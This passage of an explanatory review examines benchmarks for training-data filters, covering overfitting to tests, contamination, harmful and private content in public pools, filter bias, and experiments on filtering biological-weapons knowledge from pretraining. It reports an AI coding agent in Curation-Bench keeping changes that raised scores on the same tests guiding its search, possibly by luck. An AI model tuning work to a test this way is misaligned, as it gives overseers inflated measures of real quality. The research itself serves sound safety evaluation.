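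The same has happened to DataComp's average. Wizwand's *Zero-shot classification on DataComp (test)* compares five training methods on the same dataset, DFN-1B, and their averages range from 56.24 to 57.34. That 1.1-point spread comes from the training method alone, and it is nearly twice DFN's lead over DataComp-1B's filter at the xlarge scale. These are reasonable experiments, but their scores can't be listed in the same column as scores meant to compare datasets.

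### Choosing data with the tests in view

DataComp-1B was filtered to favor images like ImageNet's, which the rules allow. This helped less on unrelated tests than on ImageNet, so its win is weaker evidence of general quality than its ImageNet score suggests. Later entrants have favored such images even more strongly.

*The Devil is in the Details* (2023) describes an entry with a separate step to improve digit recognition. Two of the 38 tests, MNIST and SVHN, measure this skill. If such a step raised both scores by ten points and changed nothing else, the average would rise by 20/38, or about half a point. That is more than the 0.4-point lead in average score that the final version of *Filter Like You Test* claims over earlier methods that use only public resources. Better digit recognition alone could therefore decide first place, though most developers would hardly notice the difference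 in their model.

Shechter and Carmon's method, FLYT, makes the targeting explicit. It trains two models together. A scoring model gives each web pair in a batch a weight w, and a CLIP model with parameters θ takes one training step on the weighted batch:

θ′ = θ − η ∇L(θ, w)

FLYT then measures the loss of the updated model θ′ on examples from the training sets of downstream tasks, such as ImageNet. Because θ′ depends on the weights, FLYT can compute how changing each weight would have changed that loss. It then adjusts the scoring model to give higher scores to pairs that help with the downstream tasks.

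Scoring pairs from scratch this way worked only about as well as DataComp's baselines. Shechter and Carmon did better when they used the same training to combine 12 existing filter scores into one. They then sampled pairs with repeats to build the dataset. Each time the program picks a pair, it subtracts a penalty α from that pair's score, so a smaller α allows more copies of the highest-scoring pairs. Some pairs in the best-scoring dataset appear 56 times.

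| Method, medium scale | ImageNet | Six related tests | Retrieval | Average over 38 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLYT alone | 31.6% | 0.251 | 0.276 | 0.323 |
| 12 scores combined, top 20% of pairs | 35.9% | 0.294 | 0.310 | 0.371 |
| 12 scores combined, sampling with α = 0.25 | 39.5% | 0.309 | 0.310 | 0.378 |
| 12 scores combined, sampling with α = 0.15 | 40.1% | 0.311 | 0.292 | 0.375 |

The last row has the record ImageNet score. Compared with taking the top 20%, it gains 4.2 points on ImageNet and 1.7 on each of the six related tests, or 14.4 points in total. The average over all 38 tests rises by 0.4 points, or about 15 points in total, so the other 31 tests together gain almost nothing, and retrieval gets worse. The third row scores 0.6 points lower on ImageNet but does better elsewhere, so it is the better choice for a developer who wants a general model.

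The breadth of DataComp's tests is a decent defence against filters tuned to ImageNet, provided that people read the average and the category scores as well as the ImageNet column. The tests include satellite pictures and tissue samples, which have little in common with ImageNet, and a filter that helped only with ImageNet would barely move the average. The defence is weaker against an entrant who targets many of the 38 tests at once.

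### Winning by trying many times

An entrant can also overfit without ever looking at a test question, by building many datasets and keeping whichever scores best. If n equally good datasets have scores that vary by chance with standard deviation σ, the best of them will beat the average by roughly

1.5σ for n = 10 and 2.2σ for n = 50

Curation-Bench, by Kang and colleagues, shows this happening within a single session. The agent Claude Code made ten attempts to pick 10,000 useful examples from a pool of 665,000, seeing its scores after every attempt and keeping a change when the score rose. The last three versions it kept scored 33.63, 33.70 and 33.74, and differed mainly in how many examples came from each source. Random selections had a standard deviation of 0.3, so the last two improvements could easily be luck.

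Kang and colleagues partly allow for this by comparing the agents with the best of ten random selections, which scored 32.5, rather than with the average of 31.9. Claude Code's sessions averaged 33.7, so it had probably found better data. They also report that results kept improving as agents got up to 50 attempts, but with σ = 0.3, luck alone would add about 0.2 points between the tenth attempt and the fiftieth. On DataComp's small scale, where the agent beat the CLIP-score filter, its final score came from the same 38 tests that had guided its search.

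Fresh tests would show how much of such a gain is real. The three test sets that Gadre and colleagues kept secret were due for release in 2024, but they seem to have been little used since. DataComp's instructions to entrants don't mention them, and Shechter and Carmon, like Nicolicioiu and colleagues, judge their datasets by the 38 public tests. The secret sets therefore provide no check on these later results.

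Shechter and Carmon did take one easy precaution. They didn't use the small scale until the very end of the project, when they set a new record there too. They therefore probably hadn't just tuned their method to accidents of the medium-scale runs. They could still have overfit to the tests, which are the same at both scales.

### Test questions in the training data

Contamination is a more direct problem for language models, because people post exam questions and answers on the web and crawlers collect them. Li and colleagues searched DCLM-Baseline for questions from MMLU and HellaSwag. They flagged any document that contained both the last sentence of a question and one of its answer options, and deleted the matching text. They used only the last sentence of each question because some MMLU questions follow a long passage, which a web page may format differently. Then they trained a new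 7B-2x model on the cleaned data.

| Test | Original data | Matches removed |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 51.8 | 52.7 |
| HellaSwag | 77.9 | 78.4 |

Both scores rose slightly, when they should have fallen if the model had been repeating memorised answers. Copied questions are therefore unlikely to explain DCLM-Baseline's lead of more than 13 points over FineWeb-Edu on MMLU at this scale.

This comparison could have missed smaller effects. Suppose the model had seen a share c of the questions, raising its accuracy on them from 50% to 90%. Its overall score would then be inflated by 40c points, or 4 points if it had seen a tenth of the exam and 0.8 if it had seen a fiftieth. Li and colleagues' main 7B-2x run scored 50.8 on MMLU, a point below the uncleaned run in this comparison, so an effect of 0.8 points would be indistinguishable from ordinary differences between runs.

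The search also depended on matching text, so it would miss a question that someone had reworded or translated, or a study guide that explains the answer without repeating the question. Deleting the matched strings leaves the rest of the page in place, including any explanation of why the answer is right. The experiment covers two of DCLM's 53 tests.

Test contamination is a growing problem in the mixing track, where entrants can add newer text. A public dataset on Hugging Face now contains the inputs for MMLU and all 22 CORE tests, extracted from the batches that DCLM's code feeds to a model. DCLM-Pool's crawls end before 2023, so they can't include that copy, but a later crawl could.

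## Harmful and private content in the published data pools

Web crawls can collect pornography, images of abuse and private documents. Benchmark organisers must decide whether to remove this material before they publish a pool. Gadre and colleagues screened CommonPool before publishing it. Li and colleagues gave personal and sensitive content in DCLM-Pool no special treatment, because they wanted the pool to represent the raw web.

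### Screening the pool or leaving it raw

Gadre and colleagues used one classifier for captions and another for images. The caption classifier, Detoxify, is an open-source language model that recognises toxic comments. It scored each caption from 0 to 1 in seven categories, such as threats, insults and sexually explicit language, and they discarded the pair if any score was above 0.1. The cutoff was a compromise. At 0.01, Detoxify marked 35% of captions in a test sample as insults, compared with 1.4% at 0.1, but at 0.1 some explicit captions got through. The model also had trouble with innuendo, acronyms and multilingual text.

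The image classifier tended to remove too much. In a sample of 40,000 images, it flagged 14.4% as explicit, while Google's commercial detector flagged 3.5%. At least three quarters of the images it flagged therefore passed Google's check, and much of the 19% of pairs that the two classifiers removed was probably harmless.

Gadre and colleagues also ran a face detector over the pool and published the position of every face it found. DataComp's download program uses these positions to blur faces by default. In a test on 3,293 images, the detector found every clearly visible face in about 91% of the images that contained any. Blurring hardly affected the trained models. With one CLIP-score filter, ImageNet accuracy fell from 28.7% to 28.2%.

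Entrants in DataComp's filtering track can't win by exploiting the pairs the organisers removed during screening. They also can't try a different safety filter on those pairs or find out how much the screening lowered accuracy.

DCLM's raw pool allows both kinds of experiment. A group could delete every page that contains a phone number, train on the rest, and measure how far the CORE score falls. But the contest gives entrants no credit for such a deletion. DCLM-Baseline leaves out pages from a list of unwanted web addresses, but blocking whole sites won't remove a private document from a site that isn't on the list.

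### What got through DataComp's screen

In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) checked about 400,000 CommonPool pairs from websites that the internet company Cloudflare had sorted by subject. About 4,100 of the pairs came from sites in categories such as pornography, violence and extremism. The researchers read the captions of those pairs and found 211 that were sexually explicit, which scales up to nearly 7 million in the full pool. The true number is probably higher, since they counted only English captions from those sites.

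The most serious discovery was in LAION-5B, which includes LAION-2B. In 2023, the researcher David Thiel identified thousands of images of child sexual abuse in it, partly by comparing hashes of its images with those of known abuse images. LAION's own classifier for explicit images had missed some of them. LAION withdrew the dataset that December and released a new version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024 without links to the detected images.

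CommonPool comes from the same archive as LAION-5B and overlaps with it substantially. The classifier that screened its images was a modified version of LAION's, retrained on the same data. It scored 97.4% on a test set and the original scored 96.1%, so it may well miss some of the same images. Hong, Kohno and colleagues conclude that nobody can assume CommonPool is free of abuse material.

#### Private documents and faces

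A classifier trained to detect pornography would not be expected to flag a photograph of a passport. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, searched for private material in the small pool, which they downloaded in April 2025 with the default settings. This pool is a random thousandth of CommonPool, so each item they found represents about a thousand in the whole. They used software to read the text in images and flag possible personal details, then checked the flagged items by hand because many were false alarms. They found credit cards with security codes, driving licences, passports, social security numbers and birth certificates, and some of the documents belonged to children.

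Their most careful count was of résumés. A keyword search produced 3,634 images, of which 805 showed a legible résumé that was not obviously fake. For 168 of these, the researchers found a person online who matched the résumé in at least three details, such as job title and city. They estimate that the full pool contains between 136,000 and 200,000 résumés that could be matched this way. The estimate excludes résumés of people with no public profile and any that the keywords missed. Of the 168 matched résumés, 112 gave a physical address, and others disclosed a disability, a religion or the birth dates of the person's children.

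Removing 200,000 résumés from 12.8 billion pairs would have no measurable effect on a benchmark score, but they are hard to find. Counting those in just a thousandth of the pool required hours of manual checking.

The audit also tested DataComp's face blurring. Hong, Hutson and colleagues ran Amazon's commercial face detector on 100,000 images and examined the 1,445 in which it found a face and DataComp's detector had found none. Of these, 854 showed a human face. That is less than 1% of the sample, but is equivalent to an estimated 100 to 119 million images in the full pool. Most of the missed faces covered fewer than 400 square pixels (20 by 20), so many would be hard to recognise, but others were clear.

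Blurring faces also doesn't hide where someone took a photograph. DataComp's download program saves the data that cameras embed in image files. In a sample of 5,000 images with location tags, 28.6% gave exact coordinates.

### Whom the CLIP score leaves out

Filters designed to improve a model also change which people and places appear in its training data. Hong, Kohno and colleagues applied DataComp's CLIP-score filter to the small pool and compared how often different kinds of pairs passed. The filter kept 30% of all pairs but 48% of those with English captions, which raised the English share from 35.5% to about 57%. Web addresses from non-Western countries mostly passed less often than Western ones. Captions that mentioned gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender people passed much less often than those that mentioned other groups.

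The study's image analysis used Amazon's software to guess the gender of the person in each of about 11,000 single-face pictures. The pool had 42% more pictures labelled male than female, and filtering widened the gap to 64%. The study's term for this is exclusion amplification, because a group that was already less common loses a larger share of its pictures. The pattern did not hold for every grouping. When faces were grouped by apparent race, the filter kept pictures from the Black group most often, followed by the White group and then the Asian group.

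A program guessed these labels, and the comparison can't show that CLIP responds to gender or sexuality itself, because sites about some groups may have worse captions. The effect on the training set is the same either way, and DataComp's scoring gives entrants little reason to correct it. For example, dropping non-English captions raised the baselines' scores.

Filtering by CLIP score also removed most of the explicit captions, keeping only 11 of 211 (about 5%), although it wasn't designed to do this. This may be because such captions often consist of search terms that don't describe the picture. With so few examples, this is weak evidence that a quality filter makes image data safer, and results for text suggest the opposite.

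### A benchmark of filters meant to reduce harm

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, compared seven text filters modelled on ones developers have used. They first surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that, in recent reports, developers usually describe their harm filters only in general terms and don't release the code, so outsiders have to rebuild a filter to study it.

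Five of the seven filters target harmful text. Two of them remove any sentence containing a term from a word list. One uses Shutterstock's list of offensive words, which was used to build C4, and the other uses a shortened version of HateBase, a list of hate-speech terms. Three more are toxicity classifiers. The remaining two filters are quality classifiers, which keep documents that resemble Wikipedia or the Reddit-linked pages of OpenWebText.

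Stranisci and Hardmeier ran the filters on five samples of Common Crawl from August 2024, each with about 103,000 English documents, and counted the mentions of named people that were removed. A program found the names and matched them to Wikidata, a public database that records people's gender and place of birth. Each sample had about 128,000 such mentions. They divided the mentions by gender and by whether the person was Western or "post-colonial", which broadly means from a formerly colonised country or from a minority such as African Americans. The table shows the share of mentions each filter removed.

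| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| HateBase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective (toxicity) | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| fastText (toxicity) | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check (toxicity) | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Resembles Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
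| Resembles OpenWebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Each of the five harm filters has its highest removal rate for one of the two groups of women. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that these filters systematically make women less visible in training data. The effect is fairly consistent in direction but small. Women account for 21.5% of mentions before filtering and 21.2% after filtering with the Shutterstock list, which removes the most of the five. The OpenWebText classifier has a larger effect in the opposite direction, raising women's share to 24.7%.

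Some removals are what the filters' designers intended. Among Western women, the occupation the harm filters removed most often was pornographic actor, which was not one of the five most common before filtering. Other removals are mistakes, such as those triggered by the phrase "married to", one of the five most frequent matches for the HateBase list.

The filters also disagree about what is harmful. The fastText classifier flagged 2,649 sentences, and profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of them. A developer who reports removing toxic text therefore tells readers very little unless the report names the filter.

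The two quality classifiers were no substitute for a harm filter, because the text they kept had a higher proportion of sentences flagged by the harm filters than the original text. The classifier based on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences and more than 90% of flagged sentences. The one based on OpenWebText kept 55% of all sentences and 69% of flagged sentences. These classifiers resemble two of the alternatives that Li and colleagues tried for DCLM, but Stranisci and Hardmeier didn't test the classifier that DCLM adopted. That classifier prefers helpful answers, so it might give a different result.

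Stranisci and Hardmeier inspected what the filters removed but trained no models on what was left. Inspection takes little compute and shows which sentences and whose names disappear, but it can't show whether a model trained on the filtered text would be less toxic or know less about women. They cite a 2024 study by Longpre and colleagues, which found that removing toxic text from pretraining data made models worse at recognising toxicity. Training models with DCLM's fixed recipe on each filtered version of its raw pool would measure such effects, though the effect of losing 4% of a group's mentions may be too small to detect.

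The mentions also cover only people who have a Wikipedia page. A filter could treat politicians and actors evenly and still remove many pages where members of a minority write about their own lives.

### Who can obtain what a pool contains

Once organisers publish a pool, they lose control over who has its harmful content. Hong, Hutson and colleagues report that users had downloaded DataComp's datasets, including the smaller subsets, about 2.2 million times. The organisers meant CommonPool for research, but its licence doesn't forbid commercial use. Anyone can switch off the face blurring, and the published face positions make it easy to extract the faces.

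Correcting a data pool after publication affects only people who download it later. LAION could stop distributing LAION-5B, but it couldn't recall copies already downloaded. CommonPool offers some protection because it distributes images as links, so once an owner takes an image down, later users of the pool can't download it from that link. But the caption stays in the pool and may contain the person's name. DCLM-Pool contains the text itself, so a page remains available there after its author deletes it.

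Hong, Hutson and colleagues argue that people who download the data also take on legal duties. Under the European Union's data protection law, a résumé is personal data even if anyone can view it online. California and Oregon exempt some public information, but those exemptions wouldn't necessarily cover a leaked document.

A published pool can add risk by making this material much easier to find, even though much of it was already on the open web and Common Crawl gives its archive to anyone. CommonPool comes with CLIP vectors that let a user search its images by typing a description.

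Deciding whether to screen the pool would be harder for a hazard-filter benchmark. If the organisers removed dangerous documents before release, the filters would have nothing to catch. If they published the pool with those documents included, anyone could download them, and any labels supplied for scoring the filters would identify which ones were dangerous. DataComp's screened pool and DCLM's raw pool are both public, so a hazard-filter benchmark could not follow either model without restricting access.

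## What experiments on hazard filters have held fixed

Several research groups have tested hazard filters much as DataComp and DCLM test quality filters. Each group trained one model on unfiltered data and others on filtered data with the same recipe, then compared the models' scores. But the pool, the recipe and the tests differ between studies.

### A hazard filter on DCLM's text

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried to keep knowledge about biological weapons out of language models whose parameters anyone can download. The team came from the nonprofit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each.

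O'Brien and colleagues took their first 500 billion tokens from a deduplicated version of DCLM's quality-filtered dataset, so their hazard filter ran on text that a quality classifier had already sifted. The last 50 billion tokens were half DCLM text and half other sources, mainly scientific papers, instruction data and Wikipedia. They included a lot of science because a filter can't remove knowledge that the unfiltered model never had.

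The recipe is also close to DCLM's. The model size, tokenizer and context length match DCLM's 7B scales, and a run of 550 billion tokens would be about 7B-4x in DCLM's naming. But the architecture comes from Pythia, an older family of open models, and the learning rate peaks at 0.0003, where DCLM's 7B recipe uses 0.002. One run took about 15,600 H100 hours, roughly twice as many as DCLM's largest scale.

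The filter has two steps:

1. A program looks for 6,178 blocklisted terms, which a language model had extracted from papers on hazardous biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the corpus.
2. A small classifier, fine-tuned from a model called ModernBERT, scores the remaining documents, and the program deletes those above a threshold.

The blocklist flagged 8.4% of the web documents. In a labelled test set it caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. That share is probably much lower on the web, where hazardous documents are rarer than in the test set. The list includes Taq DNA polymerase, an enzyme that genetics laboratories use every day. A stricter filter can skip the classifier and delete everything the blocklist flags.

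Building the filter and running both steps on the whole corpus took 0.83% as much compute as training the model. O'Brien and colleagues counted 8.32 operations per parameter per token for training, because their code repeats some calculations to save memory. With DCLM's figure of 6, the ratio would be about 1.2%.

They tried four combinations of the two versions, with the architecture, hyperparameters and number of training tokens fixed. The last column is the average score on MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading.

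| Filter, first 500 billion tokens | Filter, last 50 billion | Hazard test, multiple choice | Hazard test, full answers | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist only | Blocklist only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist only | Both steps | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Both steps | Both steps | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |
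| Both steps | Blocklist only | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% | 56.2% |

### Near chance in one format

The hazard tests come from WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a multiple-choice test of knowledge used as a proxy for hazardous biology, chemistry and cyber capability. Each question has four options, so random guessing should score 25%. But always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, which is higher than the 40% to 41% the filtered models scored on the full set.

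O'Brien and colleagues therefore made two revised versions. For the first, they asked three other language models to pick an answer without seeing the question, only the options. They dropped the 405 questions that all three got right and kept 868. For the second, they compared the probabilities that the model being tested gave to each complete answer, much as LightEval does for MMLU, so the model never saw the options together.

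With full answers, the filtered models scored between 24% and 27%, which is chance. With multiple choice, they scored between 34% and 37%, keeping at least half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance. They may have learned tricks for multiple-choice questions that the screening missed, or they may have kept some real knowledge that doesn't show in the full-answer format because it is too hard. The study's results are usually summarized as "near chance", which is true only of the full-answer version.

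The four filters are too close to rank. The standard error from the choice of questions is about 1.6 points on the multiple-choice version and 1.3 on the full-answer version, and the filters differ by less than three points on each. The filter with the best multiple-choice result has the worst full-answer result. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models is at least six points in both formats, so it is probably real.

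O'Brien and colleagues report no observed degradation of unrelated abilities. That is a fair summary, although using only the blocklist throughout lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points. Some of that loss may be intended, since MMLU has a section on virology. Three of the four filtered models have a higher general average than the unfiltered one, mostly because of LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage. LAMBADA scores ranged from 47.1% to 54.1%. Removing virology papers is unlikely to raise LAMBADA scores, so the range may just reflect variation between training runs.

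The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on hazardous biology, over ten times more than models with safeguards added after training. They could still use hazardous information when it was in the prompt.

### A third of the above-chance score

In a similar experiment at Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and the other on the same data without documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* describes the models as medium-sized but doesn't disclose their parameter count, the data pool or the token budget.

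Accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33% reduction, which looks wrong until chance comes into it:

relative score = (accuracy with filter − chance) / (accuracy without filter − chance) = (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above chance, and the filter removed 2.9 of those points, or a third. DCLM's centred accuracy gives the same ratio because the 1 − r in its denominator cancels.

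The share of the above-chance score that the filter removed is a ratio of two small numbers, so it is sensitive to error. Chen and colleagues report each accuracy with an error of plus or minus 0.4 points. If that is one standard error, the filter could plausibly have removed anything from 22% to 44%. The share also depends on what counts as chance. If a model of this size could reach 28% with tricks such as picking the longest answer, only 5.7 points of the unfiltered model's score would reflect real knowledge, and a fall of 2.9 points would remove half of that knowledge.

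The filter did not significantly reduce scores on MMLU or on its chemistry and biology questions, or how well the model predicted prose and code. Mathematics scores were too noisy to show a consistent effect. These results are for one of the several thresholds at which Chen and colleagues trained models. A developer who accepted more damage to chemistry and biology could remove more hazardous knowledge.

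#### The most accurate classifier made a worse filter

Chen and colleagues compared their classifiers first by F1, a standard measure of accuracy. If P is the share of flagged documents that are really harmful and R is the share of harmful documents that the classifier flags, then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model given written instructions on what to flag, scored 0.96, and a much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. Running the large model on the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so the small model did the first pass and the large one was tried as a second step.

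They then trained models on the filtered data. The small classifier worked well alone, and adding a list of dangerous names and substances made no consistent difference. Adding the large model as a second step slightly increased the hazard score, so choosing by F1 would have meant picking the wrong filter. DCLM similarly found that human ratings didn't predict which quality filter would produce the better model.

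Chen and colleagues had no labelled web pages, so they asked Claude to write harmful and harmless documents and measured F1 on those. They suspect these documents are a flawed test, because real web pages may be harder to classify, or just different.

### Deleting documents or deleting tokens

A farming article may contain one sentence about foodborne illness. A document filter has to either discard the whole article or keep the sentence. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) built filters that can remove such a sentence and leave the rest.

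The experiments used two methods, loss masking and removal. Loss masking leaves the unwanted tokens in the text but ignores them when adjusting the parameters, so the model reads them without learning to predict them. Removal replaces each unwanted token with a placeholder, so the model doesn't read it either.

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, each on roughly the compute-optimal number of tokens for its size. Models this small are too weak for tests of dangerous capabilities to be useful, so the researchers used medicine as a stand-in for the hazard and biology as the neighbouring subject to preserve. Their main measure was the model's loss, which a good filter should raise on medical papers and leave low on biology papers.

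#### The comparison with document filtering

Rathi and Radford's comparison of the two kinds of filter is closer to a fair one than any in the other studies. Both classifiers used the same 224-million-parameter language model and were trained on the same 128,000 documents. Rathi and Radford set each classifier to remove different shares of the corpus's tokens, from 3% to 50%, and trained a 521-million-parameter model at each setting.

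This gives each filter a curve instead of a single score. A stricter filter usually raises both losses, so a single score comparing a strict document filter with a lenient token filter would mostly measure strictness. Token filtering did better throughout the curves, giving a lower biology loss for the same medical loss.

The mix of medical and non-medical tokens within documents may explain this. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical, so deleting the documents also removed the other half. Only about 23% of all documents had no medical tokens, so a document filter strict enough to catch every medical token would delete most of the corpus.

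The classifiers did differ in their training labels. Claude labelled whole documents, while the token labels came from another language model's internal features that activate on medical text. Some of the advantage could come from the labels, though the document classifier had the higher F1 on its own task (0.94 against 0.89).

#### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

Rathi and Radford also report how much training the filter wastes on the target subject. Take a filtered model trained with compute C and find its medical loss. Then find the compute C₀ that an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. The slowdown is

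C / C₀

At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was over 7,000-fold for token removal and about 30-fold for document filtering. Both slowdowns grew with model size, so filtering was more effective for larger models, at least over this range.

The figure of 7,000 is less well supported than the comparison of curves. Compute here grows with the square of model size, so the largest model used about 900 times as much as the smallest. An unfiltered model with a 7,000th of the largest model's compute would be smaller than any that Rathi and Radford trained, so the figure seems to depend on extending the trend line beyond their models. They also set each classifier at its own best F1 for this measurement, so the two filters may have removed different shares of tokens.

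Loss also shows a larger difference between the two kinds of filter than some other tests do. On two medical licensing and entrance exams, models trained with either kind scored around chance. But token filtering did much more damage when the models wrote free answers to common health questions, and one token-filtered model wrote that bullying and peer pressure cause botulism.

#### A small contest between classifiers

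In another experiment, Rathi and Radford compared six token classifiers, each set to remove exactly 20% of tokens. The classifiers with higher F1 scores were also better filters. This seems to contradict Anthropic's result, but Rathi and Radford measured F1 on pages from FineWeb-Edu, the corpus they were going to filter, while Chen and colleagues measured it on documents written by Claude. Accuracy may be a good guide to a filter's value only if the test documents resemble the pool.

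They also found that starting the filter 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective, measured by the slowdown. So a filter that runs from the beginning has a large advantage over one that a developer adds later, even if the two make identical decisions.

### Other experiments from 2026

Some newer work measures how hard it is to teach a filtered model what the filter removed. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) trained models on a filtered corpus and, between ordinary training steps, adjusted the parameters to make the models worse at predicting medical text. At 1 billion parameters, matching an unfiltered model took over 20 times as many tokens of medical fine-tuning with this method as with filtering alone. A fixed-recipe benchmark would have to exclude the method, because it changes the training procedure as well as the data. It would still be a useful reference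 point for how much protection is possible beyond what filtering alone provides.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tests filtering on models that read protein sequences instead of text. Developers of biological models already filter their data. Evo 2's training set, for example, leaves out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. The experiment trains ESM-2 protein models of several sizes with several levels of filtering, then measures the compute needed to restore the lost ability by fine-tuning. It varies model size and filter strictness together, which most of the text studies don't, but its results can't be applied to text without further evidence.

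### What takes the place of the deleted text

A filter that deletes text leaves a gap in the fixed training budget, and the choice of what fills it can change the result.

Suppose a corpus of 100 billion tokens contains 1 billion tokens of hazardous biology and 4 billion of harmless biology. A filter deletes all of the hazardous biology and, by mistake, 3 billion tokens of the harmless biology. If random text from the remaining corpus fills the gap, the model sees only about 1 billion tokens of harmless biology. If harmless biology fills it, the model sees 5 billion, 1 billion more than without a filter. The filter would therefore look damaging only in the first experiment.

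The studies handled the loss of filtered data differently. Chen and colleagues started with a larger pool so that the filtered and unfiltered datasets had the same number of examples. In Rathi and Radford's token filtering, masked tokens and placeholders keep their positions in the text, so the model learns from fewer tokens per document.

O'Brien and colleagues made slightly more than one pass through the filtered data. When they used both filter steps on the last 50 billion tokens, they replaced the deleted documents with ones that the blocklist had flagged and the classifier had cleared. These were mostly harmless documents on related subjects, so the amount of science in the mix stayed about the same.

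A co-author of the study has since reported that replacing flagged documents with extra general biology repaired most of the loss of harmless knowledge. The published scores are compatible with this. Among the models that used only the blocklist on the first 500 billion tokens, MMLU was 43.2% without replacement and 44.8% with it, close to the unfiltered model's 44.9%. But the model with replacement also had a more precise filter in the last stage, and either change could have raised the score. In the other pair of models, the same two changes raised it by less than a point.

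O'Brien and colleagues also added false biology to the last stage, using hazardous papers that Claude had rewritten with wrong information. They hoped this would make the real facts harder to learn later. It gave no clear improvement over filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false papers often raised the filtered models' hazard scores. The researchers suspect the papers taught the models enough biological vocabulary to guess better on the tests. Replacement data can therefore affect the hazard score as well as the capability scores.

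### Filters built around their tests

All three main studies used their hazard tests, or material closely related to them, to develop their filters. WMDP includes a collection of biology papers, among them the sources of its questions. O'Brien and colleagues took their blocklist from those papers and trained their classifier on them. Chen and colleagues generated their harmful test documents by having Claude answer WMDP questions, then tested the trained models on WMDP. Rathi and Radford defined medicine mainly by the topics in the medical exams they used.

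DataComp's entrants do something similar, with the same effect, when they select images that look like ImageNet's. The hazard score probably overstates how well a filter removes dangerous knowledge that the test doesn't cover. This would matter less if every filter benefited equally, but a blocklist drawn from a test's source papers benefits more than a classifier whose developers only checked it against the questions.

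### Why nobody can rank these filters

*Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* describes Anthropic's results as similar to those of O'Brien's own team. Both teams lowered the hazard score with little visible damage elsewhere, but their results can't be compared more closely. O'Brien's team removed 46% of the above-chance score on all of WMDP's biology questions using only its blocklist, while Anthropic's filter removed 33% on Anthropic's own selection of WMDP questions. Without filtering, O'Brien's model scored 52.8% and Anthropic's scored 33.7%, so filtering had different amounts of knowledge to remove. Anthropic's filter also had to cover chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

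A fair ranking of hazard filters would need to use the same data pool, training recipe, replacement rule and tests for every filter. The table shows how the three studies differ on these points and in what they measured.

| | O'Brien and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Rathi and Radford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge to remove | Biological threats | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medicine, as a stand-in |
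| Pool | Deduplicated DCLM text, then a mix rich in science | Not disclosed | FineWeb-Edu |
| Model size | 6.9 billion parameters | "Medium" | 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters |
| Training budget | 550 billion tokens | Not disclosed | Compute-optimal for each size |
| Unit removed | Documents | Documents | Tokens, compared with documents |
| Share removed | 8.4% of web documents with the blocklist alone | Not disclosed | 3% to 50% of tokens in the main comparison |
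| Replacement | Repeated text, with harmless science in some final stages | New text from a larger pool | None for removed tokens |
| Hazard test | Two revised versions of WMDP's biology questions | WMDP questions | Loss on medical papers, medical exams and free answers |
| Capability test | MMLU, common sense and reading | MMLU, mathematics, prose and code | Loss on other papers, MMLU and free answers |
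| Main result | 35% to 50% of the above-chance score removed with multiple choice, at least 84% with full answers | 33% of the above-chance score removed | 7,000-fold slowdown with token removal, 30-fold with document filtering |

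## Designing a shared benchmark for hazard filters

No published benchmark appears to rank hazard filters by training the same model on the data each one lets through, though a short search could easily have missed a recent one. The closest is a comparison that Stranisci and Hardmeier call a benchmark, but it involved no training and didn't cover hazardous knowledge.

Forum posts have proposed parts of this idea. *Is there a safe version of the common crawl* asks for a copy of Common Crawl with the dangerous parts removed or at least labelled. *On excluding dangerous information from training* calls on researchers to build a standard filtering tool that any developer could adopt. O'Brien wants more public and fully transparent research, partly because his team's positive results are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's negative ones. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found no company report that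 gave the amount of text removed or the measured effect on the model.

What follows is therefore an analysis of the choices such a benchmark would involve, with published experiments as evidence where they exist.

### Two scores instead of one

A hazard filter needs one score for the dangerous knowledge it keeps out of a model and another for the benign knowledge the model still has. Let H₀ and H₁ be the accuracy of the unfiltered and filtered models on a hazard test, and B₀ and B₁ their accuracy on a benign one. Then

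removal = (H₀ − H₁) / (H₀ − chance)

retention = (B₁ − chance) / (B₀ − chance)

Removal is 0 if the filter had no effect and 1 if the filtered model can only guess. Chen and colleagues reported a 33% reduction using the same measure.

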